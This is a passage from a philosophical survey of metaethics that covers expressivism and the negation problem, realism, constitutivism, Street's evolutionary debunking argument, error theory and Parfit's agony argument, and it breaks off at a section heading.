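An expressivist might say that thinking murder wrong is disapproving of murder. But "not" can be added to "Jon disapproves of murder" in only two places, giving "Jon does not disapprove of murder" and "Jon disapproves of not murdering." Neither means that Jon thinks murder is permissible, which is the state of mind that "Murder is not wrong" is meant to express.

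Perhaps "not wrong" expresses disapproval of something else. Schroeder (2008), in *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, proves that this won't work. Suppose that "Stealing is not wrong" expresses disapproval of *x*, which has to be something incompatible with stealing if the sentence is to contradict "Stealing is wrong". Similarly, suppose that "Not stealing is not wrong" expresses disapproval of *y*, which is incompatible with not stealing. Then anyone who does *x* doesn't steal and anyone who does *y* does, so *x* and *y* are incompatible with each other. It follows that the two sentences should contradict each other. But they don't. Together they say that stealing is optional, which is false but not contradictory. (The same pair of sentences about whistling would be true.)

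Expressivists have usually said that "Murder is wrong" expresses disapproval of murder, while "Murder is not wrong" expresses tolerance of it. Schroeder asks why a person can't coherently disapprove of murder and tolerate it. The clearest examples of clashing attitudes involve a single attitude towards incompatible things, such as believing that grass is green and believing that it isn't, or intending to go out and intending to stay in. Some attitudes don't clash even then, since a person can consistently wonder whether it will rain and wonder whether it won't. Disapproval and tolerance, by contrast, are two attitudes towards one thing. Expressivists can stipulate that the two clash, but they still have to explain why.

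He compares this to a woman who believes in two unrelated properties, permissibility and impermissibility. She says that by "not permissible" she means "impermissible", and that nothing could have both properties. Her use of "not" will never cause her problems, but we would still want to know why nothing could have both.

The problem grows with longer sentences. "Murder is wrong and stealing is wrong" can't simply express disapproval, for reasons like those that apply to "not", so it must express a new attitude, and its negation must express another. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept that there is a distinct kind of state of mind for every logical form. Each of these many kinds has to conflict with exactly the right others, whereas a single attitude, belief, is enough for all descriptive sentences.

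Schroeder thinks that Gibbard does no better. Gibbard in effect lets "Lying is not wrong" rule out whatever "Lying is wrong" leaves open. This describes the state of mind that expressivists need, but gives no reason to believe that such a state exists. Gibbard's later theory had a further fault because it used imaginary people with complete plans, who for every act either plan to do it or plan not to. These people are never indifferent, so they can't treat an act as optional, and the theory fails to distinguish thinking that murder is not wrong from thinking that not murdering is wrong. Dreier repaired this by allowing the planners to be indifferent, as distinct from undecided.

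Gibbard responds by treating disagreement with a state of mind as basic. Most people understand what it is to disagree with someone's plan, and on his view "Lying is not wrong" expresses disagreement with the state of thinking that lying is wrong. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and cognitivists also assume that beliefs with incompatible contents clash. But they need to assume this only about belief, and can then explain all the other cases by the contents of beliefs. Schroeder tries to give expressivists an equally economical explanation.

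### Being for

He begins with an ordinary word, "green", for which the same problem does not arise. Thinking that grass is green has two parts, an attitude of belief and the property of being green, and "not" can go between them. If it were instead a single, unanalysable attitude towards grass, "believing-green", there would be no way to get from it to thinking that grass is *not* green, and nothing to explain why the two clash.

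Schroeder proposes that expressivists divide disapproval in the same way, so that there is a place for every "not". The general attitude is "being for" something, which involves tending to do it, other things being equal. To disapprove of murder is to be for blaming people for murder, though something other than blame, such as avoidance, would also work.

| Jon's view | With "disapproves" | With "is for" |
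|---|---|---|
| He does not think murder wrong | He does not disapprove of murder | He is not for blaming for murder |
| He thinks murder not wrong | No place for "not" | He is for not blaming for murder |
| He thinks not murdering wrong | He disapproves of not murdering | He is for blaming for not murdering |

If someone thinks that murder is wrong and also that it isn't, they favor both blaming people for murder and not blaming them. Nobody could do both, so the two judgments clash for the same kind of reason that intending to go out clashes with intending to stay in.

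This also works for Geach's argument. A person who accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion is for

- blaming for lying,
- either not blaming for lying or blaming for getting one's brother to lie, and
- not blaming for getting one's brother to lie.

It is impossible to do all three. This explanation assumes only that being for incompatible things is incoherent. It doesn't depend on what lying or blaming is, so it makes every argument of this form valid. Intention seems to be an attitude other than belief that works this way, although some philosophers think that intentions conflict only because anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. If they are right, expressivists lose their best model for such an attitude.

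The solution is elegant, but it has difficulty with sentences that combine moral and descriptive claims. "Murder is wrong and grass is green", for example, contradicts both "Murder is not wrong" and "Grass is not green". If the mixed sentence expresses a state of being for something, the solution doesn't explain why it contradicts "Grass is not green", which expresses an ordinary belief. If the mixed sentence expresses a belief, the solution doesn't explain why it contradicts "Murder is not wrong". A third kind of attitude would bring back the original problem. Schroeder concludes that all sentences, including "Grass is green", would have to express states of being for something. Belief would then be a kind of practical attitude.

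That conclusion is awkward for people who became expressivists because they thought belief and desire were fundamentally different. Schroeder isn't an expressivist and doesn't think the resulting theory is true. He worked it out to see what expressivists would have to accept, and Silk reports that Schroeder later argued in detail that it fails for various complex sentences. *Being for* shows that attitudes can have a logic, but not that the attitudes people express with "wrong" have the structure this logic requires.

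### Preferring, not preferring and being indifferent

*Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* argues that "required", "permissible" and "forbidden" already have enough structure because they contain hidden quantifiers (words like "all" and "some"). Silk's theory uses quantifiers too. When a speaker says that Mara must repay, he expresses a state in which *all* the possibilities he ranks highest are ones where she repays. If he says that she doesn't have to, he expresses a state in which *some* of those possibilities are ones where she doesn't.

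The attitude behind these rankings is conditional weak preference. It is conditional because it ranks options given certain circumstances, such as that Mara has the money, and weak because it ranks one option *at least as high* as another. Write "repay ≽ keep" for ranking repaying at least as high as keeping the money. With two options there are four possible states:

| | keep ≽ repay | not: keep ≽ repay |
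|---|---|---|
| **repay ≽ keep** | Indifferent | Prefers repaying |
| **not: repay ≽ keep** | Prefers keeping | No preference |

A person who is indifferent has compared the options and ranks them equally, whereas someone with no preference hasn't ranked them at all. Disapproval is too simple to capture this distinction. A speaker who thinks that Mara must repay prefers repaying, and one who thinks that she mustn't prefers keeping the money. One who thinks only that she doesn't have to repay ranks keeping the money at least as high as repaying. Someone with no view on the matter hasn't ranked the two options.

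The theory has to explain why it is inconsistent to say both that Mara must repay and that she doesn't have to. Silk argues that the combined preferences would be incoherent, because Mara can't repay in all of the speaker's highest-ranked possibilities and not repay in some of them.

Starr agrees that preferences can be incoherent, but he doesn't think this is an example. A person's preferences are incoherent if she strictly prefers repaying to keeping the money and also strictly prefers keeping it to repaying. Whichever option she considers, she prefers the other, so she can't use her preferences to choose, which is what preferences are for. But no one can have a ranking in which all the highest possibilities involve repaying and some don't, just as no ranking can cover exactly ten alternatives and also exactly twelve. So this is a contradiction in how we describe the preferences, not a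 practical fault in them.

He adds that combining the two preferences can give a coherent result. If one remark contributes "repay ≽ keep" and the other contributes "keep ≽ repay", the combination is indifference between repaying and keeping.

Silk could reply that if nobody can have the combined preferences, no further explanation is needed. But people do contradict themselves, usually without noticing, and an expressivist should be able to say what is wrong with the state of mind of someone who accepts both remarks. It is also doubtful that the fault is a practical one. Conflicting preferences are a problem for someone who has to choose, but a historian who says both that Caesar had to cross the Rubicon and that he didn't have to has made a mistake, even though it is too late for anyone to choose.

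Starr suggests that "Mara must repay" adds a preference to the hearer's state of mind and "Mara doesn't have to repay" removes it. He compares the two remarks to the actions of a robot in a bar that pours vodka into empty glasses and sucks it out of full ones. Neither an empty glass nor a full one is incoherent, but no glass can show the effects of both actions. This explains why the two remarks clash without requiring the second to express a preference of its own. An account of this kind still has to distinguish a person who rejects the claim that Mara must repay from one who has never thought about it, since neither has the preference.

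### Calling moral claims true

Most expressivists now call moral claims true in a thin sense that comes from a deflationary theory of truth, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. On this theory, calling a sentence true is just a way of asserting it, and there is no substantial relation to reality that all true sentences share. So an expressivist who disapproves of lying can say "It is true that lying is wrong" as readily as "Lying is wrong", and she can treat "It is a fact that lying is wrong" the same way. Blackburn calls this sort of project "quasi-realism" because he wants to justify talking much as a realist does without first assuming that there are moral facts.

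The grammar of moral sentences is compatible with the view that "ought" expresses a preference. "Fido is icky" has the same grammar as "Fido is a mammal", and people can agree with it, deny it or say that it is true. As Silk points out, hardly anyone would conclude from this that "icky" represents a feature of the world. But a deflationary account of truth solves very little of the embedding problem, because it explains the meaning of "lying is wrong" only when the sentence follows a phrase such as "it is true that".

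The thin sense of truth may also leave non-cognitivists with nothing to deny. If every meaningful statement can be true in this sense, and a belief is whatever such a statement expresses, then moral judgments are beliefs. Gibbard now accepts that normative convictions count as beliefs. Dreier thinks realists and expressivists still differ in how they explain moral talk. A realist will say that we talk about wrongness because some acts are wrong, or at least because there is such a property to talk about. An expressivist will explain the talk by people's attitudes, and only then allow us to speak of a property. This keeps the positions distinct, but we can't tell whether someone is an expressivist by asking whether she thinks moral claims are true.

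### Does expressing collapse into reporting?

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in 1998 that expressivism turns into speaker subjectivism. Roughly, they reason that if "Lying is wrong" expresses disapproval by convention, people must have learned to use it when they disapprove of lying. To follow the convention, they have to be able to tell whether they disapprove. If people by convention use a sentence when they believe that some condition holds, the sentence seems to mean that the condition holds. They conclude that "Lying is wrong" means that the speaker disapproves of lying.

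The reply is that this would make every sentence a report on the speaker's mind. By convention, people say "Grass is green" when they believe grass is green. But the sentence is about grass, and it would be true even if nobody believed it. So when it is appropriate to use a sentence can differ from when the sentence is true. This seems right, and cognitivists have to accept it too, since they also think assertions express beliefs.

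People can convey a state of mind without describing it, as when they boo. But Starr doubts that expressivists have shown that moral language works this way. In one model he discusses, a moral claim eliminates rankings in the same way that a factual claim eliminates possible worlds. One could equally well say that the model shows how people give each other *information* about preferences. Jackson and Pettit's argument therefore fails, but expressivists still need to explain what expressing an attitude is.

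Expressivists can at least deny that wrongness depends on their own attitudes. When an expressivist says "Lying would be wrong even if I approved of it", she expresses her present disapproval of lying in an imagined situation where she approves of it. This resembles the reply to the murder pill that our actual values determine what would be right in other circumstances.

If "ought" expresses a preference, it is hard to explain how a speaker can think that her own attitudes might be mistaken. Blackburn answers that she can wonder whether she would give them up if she were better informed, more imaginative, more sympathetic, or improved in some other way that she endorses. Andy Egan objected that some of her attitudes may be so deep that no such improvement would change them. On Blackburn's account, it seems that she can't think these are mistaken. Yet she can think that other people's deepest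 attitudes are mistaken, because an attitude could survive everything *they* count as an improvement and still conflict with hers, and this difference looks smug. She can reply that she doesn't know which of her attitudes are so deep, or whether the changes she now endorses really would be improvements, so she can doubt any particular attitude. But this reply doesn't explain why the thought "Perhaps I would keep this attitude however much I improved, and it would still be wrong" seems to make sense.

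Michael Smith raised a related problem about degrees of confidence. Someone may be certain that it is wrong to jump a queue, and much less certain that it is wrong to eat meat, while thinking that eating meat would be far worse if it is wrong at all. Desires vary in strength and in how well they survive new information. If the first corresponds to how much the wrong matters, and the second to how stable the judgment is, nothing is left to correspond to how confident the person is. A cognitivist can say that the person has a low degree of belief in a claim about something important. Several expressivists have proposed ways to distinguish confidence from importance, and their critics have replied to most of them.

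### Hybrid theories

Many of these difficulties come from denying that moral judgments are ordinary beliefs, so some philosophers hold hybrid theories, on which moral sentences express both a belief and an attitude. On Michael Ridge's theory, roughly, someone who says "Lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of a certain property and says that lying has that property. The belief is supposed to explain the logic of moral sentences, and the disapproval their connection with motivation. But the property depends on what the speaker disapproves of, so two people who use the same sentence may express different beliefs, and it is unclear what a hearer learns from it. David Copp and Daniel Boisvert avoid this by keeping the property the same for everyone. They compare moral words to slurs, which apply to a fixed group of people and also express contempt for them. Like any cognitivist, they then have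 to say which property "wrong" picks out. Hybrid theories also have some trouble with logic. "Fido is a dog" entails "Either Fido is a dog or Alice must help Timmy," but, as Silk observes, if the conclusion expresses a practical attitude, accepting it requires something of the speaker that accepting the premise did not. A hybrid theorist could say that "must" expresses the attitude only in simple sentences and contributes just a belief to complex ones. In that case the belief alone explains what follows from what, and expressivism explains only why people who sincerely say "Alice must help Timmy" usually want her to.

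## Views on which preference does not settle what one ought to do

Anyone who thinks that moral judgments are beliefs, including hybrid theorists such as Copp and Boisvert, has to say which property "wrong" refers to. Realists answer that whether an act has this property does not depend on what anyone prefers. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism about value as the claim that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including our desires and considered judgments about reasons. A realist can therefore think that Mara ought to repay even if nobody would favour it, however much their attitudes improved.

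Realists can accept that psychology matters to what one ought to do. Mara's friend will be upset if Mara keeps the money, and that may be why Mara ought to repay it. Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, points out that a realist could even think that pleasant states of mind are the only things worth pursuing for their own sake. But for the realist, the fact that the friend's distress counts against keeping the money does not depend on anyone's attitudes.

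### Irreducible reasons

Non-naturalists such as Parfit, Scanlon and Enoch think that normative facts are not natural facts. On their view, the fact that Mara's friend is relying on her counts in favour of her repaying, and we can't explain what "counts in favour" means without using another normative term. Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, quotes Parfit as saying that "counts in favour of" means roughly "gives a reason for". Parfit thought that people come to understand the idea by thinking thoughts that contain it, such as the thought that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony.

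Smith thinks it is too early to give up on analysing reasons. A reason for a belief seems to be evidence that the belief is true, and theories of perception and probability may be able to tell us what evidence is. If so, we can analyse one kind of reason, and it would be odd if reasons for action had nothing in common with it. The concept of a reason would then group unrelated things, like the concept of being either a number or a dog. Smith prefers Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal that a reason to want something is evidence that the thing is desirable. But "desirable" still needs to be explained, and a non-naturalist will say that desirability is itself irreducible.

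It is also hard to say what these facts are. *The despair of normative realism bot* quotes Parfit's claim that normative truths have "no ontological implications". He thinks they can be true in the strongest sense without normative properties existing in space and time or in some other part of reality. This avoids a strange realm of facts but brings Parfit close to expressivists like Blackburn, who also call moral claims true without adding anything to the world. Enoch is a less cautious realist, but he argues in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) that accepting irreducible truths doesn't commit him to an unacceptable metaphysics.

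### Natural facts about human needs

Naturalist realists think that moral facts are natural facts, or consist of them, and can help explain what happens. Richard Boyd thought of goodness as a group of things that meet important human needs and tend to sustain each other, such as friendship and cooperation. On a view like his, Mara ought to repay because repaying helps sustain such things, and this could be true even if she and everyone she knows were indifferent to them. David Brink also thought that natural facts make up moral facts, though he did not think this gives us definitions of moral words.

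Philippa Foot compared moral judgments with judgments about other living things. A wolf that shares the kill but never joins the hunt is defective, given how wolves live. Human beings live by relying on each other's word, so a person who ignores promises is defective in a similar way. If Mara has no desire to repay, that is part of what is wrong with her and does not excuse her.

Facts of this kind are much less mysterious. The usual objection is that Mara could accept them all and not care. Brink replied that moral judgments don't necessarily motivate people, and that most people are moved by them because they care about others. This explains well how moral facts could move anyone, but it means that the facts have no hold on an indifferent person beyond being true of her.

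### Does deliberation need irreducible truths?

Enoch's main argument for non-naturalism starts from deliberation. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets it out in steps that come to this:

1. If we can't rationally opt out of a project, and the project can't do without a certain thing, then we are justified in believing that the thing exists.
2. We can't rationally opt out of deliberating about what to do.
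3. Deliberation can't do without irreducibly normative truths.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

Enoch models the first step on science. We believe in electrons because our best explanations mention them and we can't sensibly give up explaining things. Enoch thinks we have the same kind of reason to believe in whatever we need in order to deliberate.

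Enoch supports the third step by describing how deliberation feels. Choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy feels like looking for the right answer, unlike picking one of several identical packets of cereal, where any will do. He thinks that desires can't provide this answer, because people who are deliberating know that their desires are "merely" their desires. If Mara notices that she wants the trip more than she wants her friend's trust, she has learned something about herself, but she can still ask whether to go.

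Enoch sees a difficulty in appealing to deliberation to defend irreducibly normative truths. If "deliberation" means a search for such truths, it obviously needs them, but perhaps we could opt out of it and decide in some other way. If it means just thinking about what to do, we can't opt out, but it may not need them.

Lenman argues that Enoch doesn't escape this difficulty. He imagines "schmeliberation", in which people try to meet standards set by their own deeply held concerns and are indifferent to irreducible truths. Schmeliberation can go well or badly. In Lenman's example, he is driving to Scotland on Christmas Day, when few petrol stations will be open, and he dislikes the food they sell, so he should make chicken sandwiches or he will end up with a bad pasty. Schmeliberation needn't be arbitrary either. When Albert turns on the radio to hear Bach's Mass in B minor, he can test this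 desire against thousands of others, including his ideas about what sort of life he wants. Lenman says that schmeliberating feels just like deliberating, and that if Enoch stopped believing in irreducible truths, he would still care about his family and friends and make plans.

An opponent can object that Albert's concerns are arbitrary as a whole, since he merely happens to have them. Lenman accepts that they are contingent but says that a standard based on them is still a standard. This seems right for choices about sandwiches, but less convincing when people doubt their deepest concerns. Suppose Mara suspects that she is thoroughly selfish. Lenman can say that she is using some of her concerns to criticise the others, but she may think she is asking whether *any* of them are worth having. Lenman hasn't shown that this question is confused, though her asking it doesn't show that it has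 an answer.

Worsnip objects to the first step instead. We cannot explain things without inferring that the best explanation is true, so we are entitled to rely on this kind of inference, which also leads us to believe in electrons. The corresponding inference for deliberation would go from "deliberation presupposes this" to "this exists". But nobody needs that inference to decide whether to repay a loan. At most, philosophers use it when they argue about realism, and we *can* opt out of that. So Enoch's analogy with science fails at the point where he needs it. Kelley's *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification* defends a related argument, on which creatures like us need to believe in irreducibly normative truths to inquire successfully. Even if one of these arguments works, it shows only that we are justified in believing in such truths, and justified beliefs can be false.

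### Requirements that come from being an agent

Korsgaard agrees that desires don't settle what to do, but she doesn't think people find the answer by discovering independent facts. In *The Sources of Normativity*, she starts from the human ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. Once Mara asks this about her desire to travel, she can't go ahead until she has answered it, which she does by asking whether she could endorse acting on that desire as a law for herself. If she could, the desire gives her a reason, and if not, she is obliged not to act on it.

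Korsgaard illustrates this with Plato's example of a weapon that belongs to someone else. Refusing to return it "because I want it for myself" fails the test, but refusing "because you have gone mad and may hurt someone" passes, though the act is the same. Keeping borrowed money to pay for a trip looks more like the first. But Korsgaard thinks that what someone can endorse depends on how she conceives of herself. If Mara values herself as a loyal friend, she can't cheat her friend without losing part of her identity. An egoist thinks of herself as the steward of her own interests, and her law is to promote them. Korsgaard admits that nothing in the argument so far rules this out.

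She therefore argues that everyone who acts must value humanity. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. You can't act unless you take some impulse to be a reason.
2. You can't take an impulse to be a reason unless it fits some identity that you value, such as being a friend.
3. You can't have an identity of this kind unless being human is also one of the identities you value.
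4. You can't value that identity without valuing your own humanity.
5. So you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all.

The third step is the least obvious. Korsgaard thinks people need particular identities because human beings can't have reasons without them. If Mara realises this and thinks that what human beings need doesn't matter, she can no longer take her own friendships seriously as sources of reasons. An earlier argument of Korsgaard's also relied on the general claim that whatever is the condition of all value must itself be valuable, but in *Valuing Our Humanity* she says she no longer needs that claim.

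So far, Mara has to value only *her own* humanity. Korsgaard doesn't think consistency requires her to value anyone else's, since it shows only that her friend's desires are reasons for her friend. Korsgaard argues that reasons can't be private, any more than the meanings of words can. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and would think your tormentor obliged to stop. According to Korsgaard, you have then recognised that a person's objection can give someone else a reason, so the stranger's objection gives you a reason to stop.

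Stern reports that critics have dismissed this part of her argument more brusquely than any other. John Skorupski objects that an egoist's reasons aren't private in the relevant sense, since other people can understand that Mara has a reason to keep the money without thinking that it gives them a reason to help her. This is a serious gap, because without this step the argument doesn't show that Mara ought to repay.

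### Why be an agent?

Enoch objects to all forms of constitutivism, which tries to derive requirements from the nature of agency. A chess player has to follow the rules, but they don't determine whether she should play. If the building is about to collapse, she should leave, however good her next move would be. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes Enoch's example of a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that agents necessarily have. Told that she can't act without this aim, the shmagent says she is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. To answer her, constitutivists would need to show that there is a reason to be an agent. Enoch thinks this reason can't come from the nature of agency, and concludes that constitutivism can't explain all reasons.

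Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess because someone can stop playing chess and consider whether to go on, but only an agent can consider whether to be an agent. So a shmagent who asks for reasons and weighs them is already an agent, and one who doesn't isn't taking part in the argument.

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks it is a mistake to express this point by calling agency inescapable. People escape from it whenever they fall asleep. Choosing to leave agency requires exercising it, but that doesn't make it inescapable, just as his office isn't a prison because he can leave only by doing something in it, such as standing up. Agents often have to decide whether to stop being agents for a while, for example by taking a nap or having a general anaesthetic, and the standards of agency can settle this too. He thinks constitutivism is safe because questions about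 reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. Leffler thinks new versions of the objection survive the standard replies.

The replies to the original objection seem good, but they don't show that agency requires anything in particular, and Ferrero explicitly sets that question aside. A selfish Mara can weigh reasons, make plans and stick to them. Unless Korsgaard's argument about other people works, she can keep the money and still be an agent, so she has no need to become a shmagent.

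### How could evolved creatures know?

According to non-naturalists, normative truths don't cause anything, so they can't cause people to believe in them. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) accepts that realists must explain how people have access to these truths. Street argues that evolution makes this very difficult to explain.

Street's first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that helping one's children is worthwhile and that kindness calls for kindness in return. Hardly anyone thinks that being treated well by someone is a reason to harm them, and creatures who valued things that way would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks that selection acted on older, wordless tendencies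 to feel that one thing calls for another, and that people later put some of these into words. She doesn't claim that people inherit judgments such as "One ought to help those who help you", and she admits that the details are speculative.

Realists have to say how this influence relates to the independent truths, and Street thinks that neither of their options is acceptable:

- If there is no relation, selection has been pushing our values around without regard to the truth. It would be like sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the course. Most of our value judgments are then probably wrong.
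- If there is a relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths. Street thinks that this is a poor scientific explanation. Ancestors who cared for their children had more surviving descendants, and this would be so whether or not it is *true* that people ought to care for their children.

Views on which normative truths depend on our attitudes avoid the dilemma. If evolution shaped our attitudes, and those attitudes determine the normative truths, it is no coincidence that the two match.

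Enoch answers by looking for a third fact that connects the judgments with the truths. Suppose survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures whose judgments helped them survive, so their judgments tended to favour something good. The judgments and the truths therefore match to some extent, although neither produced the other. People can then correct and extend their judgments by reasoning.

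On Enoch's account, it is just a happy coincidence that what evolution tends to promote is good. Lenman finds this incredible, and Enoch admits that something miraculous remains. Lenman also asks how Enoch knows that survival is good. Enoch says that this is hard to deny, but creatures who evolved as we did would find it hard to deny even if it were false.

Enoch can fairly reply that nobody can defend the reliability of eyesight without relying on some observations, so realists shouldn't have to prove everything from nothing. But scientists can explain why people usually see a tree when there is one in front of them, and the tree is part of the explanation. The goodness of survival plays no part in explaining why people think survival is good. So Enoch shows that our normative beliefs could be largely true if realism is true, but the coincidence is still a reason to prefer a view that doesn't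 need it.

### Would such facts settle what to do?

Naturalists have an easier task, since natural facts can cause beliefs. Street objects that a community with different attitudes might have used "good" for a different property, and that nothing independent of everyone's attitudes would show whose use was better. Clarke-Doane, in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), quotes Boyd's remark that both communities would still be talking about something that doesn't depend on their beliefs. Timothy Williamson gives Street a similar reply in *Good as Usual* (2025), arguing that realism about value follows easily from a general theory of what properties are.

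Clarke-Doane agrees that it takes little for realism to be true, but thinks realism doesn't give people what they want from it. Suppose that Mara ought to repay the money, and that there is also a property, "ought-twin", such that she ought-twin to keep it. She might know both facts and still have to decide which to act on. Telling her that she ought to do what she ought doesn't help, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin. Clarke-Doane concludes that no fact can settle what to do, and that only non-cognitivists who, like Gibbard, equate what one ought to do with what to do avoid the problem.

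A realist may say that knowing what one ought to do is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if this states a further fact, there is also a twin of that fact. He seems right that Mara has to make her own decision, whatever the facts are. But if she keeps the money, she will still have done what she ought not to do, and that would be enough for many realists.

### Error theory

J. L. Mackie thought that ordinary moral claims are about demands that are built into the world and apply to people whatever they want. He thought there are no such demands, so moral claims are false. His view is a form of error theory, which Richard Joyce also defends.

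The philosopher Ethan Moore explains Mackie's reasoning in an interview with Veit (2026), *How to abolish morality?* If one person enjoys a cake and another doesn't, neither has failed to detect a property of the cake. The rules of chess come from what players expect of each other. But people don't withdraw a moral claim when they learn that someone doesn't care. So moral claims seem to be about a value that acts have regardless of what anyone feels about them. Such a value would be unlike anything else we know of, and so would our way of detecting it.

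An error theorist thinks it is also false that Mara ought to keep the money, but can still want her to repay it or warn her that she may lose a friend.

Error theory separates what moral claims mean from whether they are true. People who accused their neighbours of witchcraft meant that the neighbours had magical powers, and would have denied meaning only that they disliked those neighbours. That doesn't show that there were any witches. Similarly, if "Mara ought to repay" means something that no preference could make true, speaker subjectivism is false, but perhaps nothing else makes the claim true either. Rejecting preference-independent moral facts also doesn't show that moral claims are about preferences.

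Realists can resist the argument from strangeness in different ways. Foot would say that facts about what human beings need are not strange, though an error theorist will doubt that these facts make demands on people who don't care. Non-naturalists can accept that moral facts are unlike other facts but deny that this is a good reason to reject them. The argument is weak by itself, since some strange things exist, but stronger when combined with the difficulty of explaining how anyone could know such facts.

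Error theorists also disagree about the "now what" problem, the question of what to do with moral language. Joyce has suggested treating morality as a useful fiction. Mara might then think "I ought to repay" to strengthen her resolve, without believing it. Others would keep their moral beliefs and put their philosophical doubts aside in everyday life. Moore wants to abolish moral language. He grants that it restrains people, but thinks it does social harm and hinders many of our goals. It is hard to know whether he is right without seeing how reliably people would repay loans if lenders could appeal only to affection, reputation and the law.

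Moore's case for abolition appeals to people's goals, so he uses "should" in roughly the way that desire-based and end-relational theories describe. An error theorist about morality can accept that kind of "should", but one who thinks that *all* normative claims are false can't. Veit also mentions the option of using moral words to talk about preferences for how society should be. Subjectivists may say that the words have always meant this. For an error theorist it would be a change of meaning, and "Mara ought to repay" could then be true because people had started using it to say something else.

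## Whether anyone has reasons that no desire of theirs supplies

Williams was willing to say that a thoroughly selfish Mara has no reason to repay. It is much harder to say that someone who does not care about being in agony next month has no reason to avoid it. So critics of the desire-based view often set morality aside and describe people with very strange attitudes to their own lives.

The cases bear on two claims. The first is that a person has a reason only if some desire of hers supplies it. The second is that a suitable desire is enough to give her a reason. Schroeder accepts both, but Williams made only the first, so the cases against the second are a problem for Schroeder alone.

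### Agony that someone doesn't mind in advance

Parfit's agony argument comes from *On What Matters* (2011). Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, quotes it at length before replying to it. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A woman knows that some future event would put her in agony. Even after ideal deliberation, she has no desire to avoid it, and avoiding it would serve nothing else she wants.
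2. If the desire-based view is true, all her reasons depend on desires that she has now, or would have now after ideal deliberation.
3. So the view implies that she has no reason to avoid the agony.
4. But she does have a reason to avoid it.
5. So the desire-based view is false.

Parfit argues that someone could be like this even if a state isn't agony unless the person in it badly wants it to stop. She will want the agony to stop when it comes, but she may not care about it now. Shemmer (2019) gives a milder case in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. A young hiker jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. He knows that a fall might disable him and that he would then curse his younger self for the rest of his life, but he doesn't care.

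The agony argument is about what reasons require, so it threatens Williams as well as Schroeder, but it doesn't threaten everyone who explains reasons by present aims. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes three versions of that idea. On the instrumental version, people have most reason to do what would best fulfil their present desires, whatever those are. On the deliberative version, what counts is what they would want if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. On the critical version, reason may require certain desires, and people have a reason to fulfil a required desire even if they lack it. The argument is aimed at the first two versions. The critical version avoids it only because it already allows reasons that no desire supplies.

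### Counting the desire she will have

Sobel agrees that the woman has a reason to avoid the agony. He thinks a desire-based view can explain that reason by the attitude she will have when she is in pain.

Sobel starts from Parfit's account of pain. Parfit thought that being in pain is bad because one is having a sensation one dislikes, not because of the sensation itself, and that people have no reason to dislike these sensations. On this account, the reason to avoid agony comes from an attitude that nothing justifies, which sounds like a desire-based theory. Parfit denied that disliking is a kind of desire. A person can want a future pain not to happen, but can dislike a sensation only while having it, and a dislike can't be fulfilled as a desire can. Sobel answers that this distinguishes disliking a sensation from wanting not to be in pain, but that both may still be kinds of desire. He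 adds that desire-based theorists have always had most confidence in well-informed desires, and nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it.

This explains why the woman will have a reason to escape the agony once it starts. To explain why she has a reason now, Sobel proposes a "Reasons Transfer Principle":

if a person will later have a reason to get something, she now has a reason to help bring it about that she gets it.

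Parfit thought that desire-based theorists could impose only procedural conditions on deliberation. Sobel thinks his own principle is procedural, because it gives a person no guidance until she cares about one thing rather than another. He compares it with the requirement that preferences be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Transitivity also restricts what a person can end up preferring, and desire-based theorists have always accepted it.

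Thomas Nagel raised the worry that if the concerns a person will have at other times can give her reasons now, it is unclear why other people's concerns can't. Sobel answers that people exist over time, so a person's later concerns are her own, unlike her friend's. Shemmer doesn't think it follows that they give her reasons now. His birthday in ten years will be his, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. He also imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. He sees nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't attract him, and he doubts that he must start working towards it now.

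Past desires raise a similar difficulty. Someone who wanted as a child to drive a fire engine at the age of fifty has no reason to do so at that age if the desire is long gone. Sobel says that his principle can allow for this, since it leaves open which desires give people reasons in the first place. Perhaps only desires about what is happening at the time do. Shemmer objects that most desires, such as a desire to go dancing tonight, are about the future, and that it would be implausible to exclude them. He also asks how much agony a year from now should count compared with agony today or in sixty years. People differ enormously about this, and Sobel's principle doesn't settle who is right.

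These are good objections to the principle in its general form, and Sobel admits that it needs more work for cases where people's present values conflict with their future ones. He could restrict it to agony, which is all he needs to answer Parfit. But then a critic can ask why agony gets special treatment, if not because it is bad for people whatever they now want.

The reply also faces an objection based on Williams's argument that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. A desire that the woman won't have until next month can't explain what she does today. Sobel answers that a reason only has to be able to move people who deliberate soundly, and that sound deliberation includes his principle. This is consistent, but it means that Williams's argument can't be used to limit reasons to those that present desires supply. If philosophers refuse to call the resulting view desire-based,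 Sobel urges its supporters to "get over the loss of the label". On his view, all reasons would still come from things that people happen to care about.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

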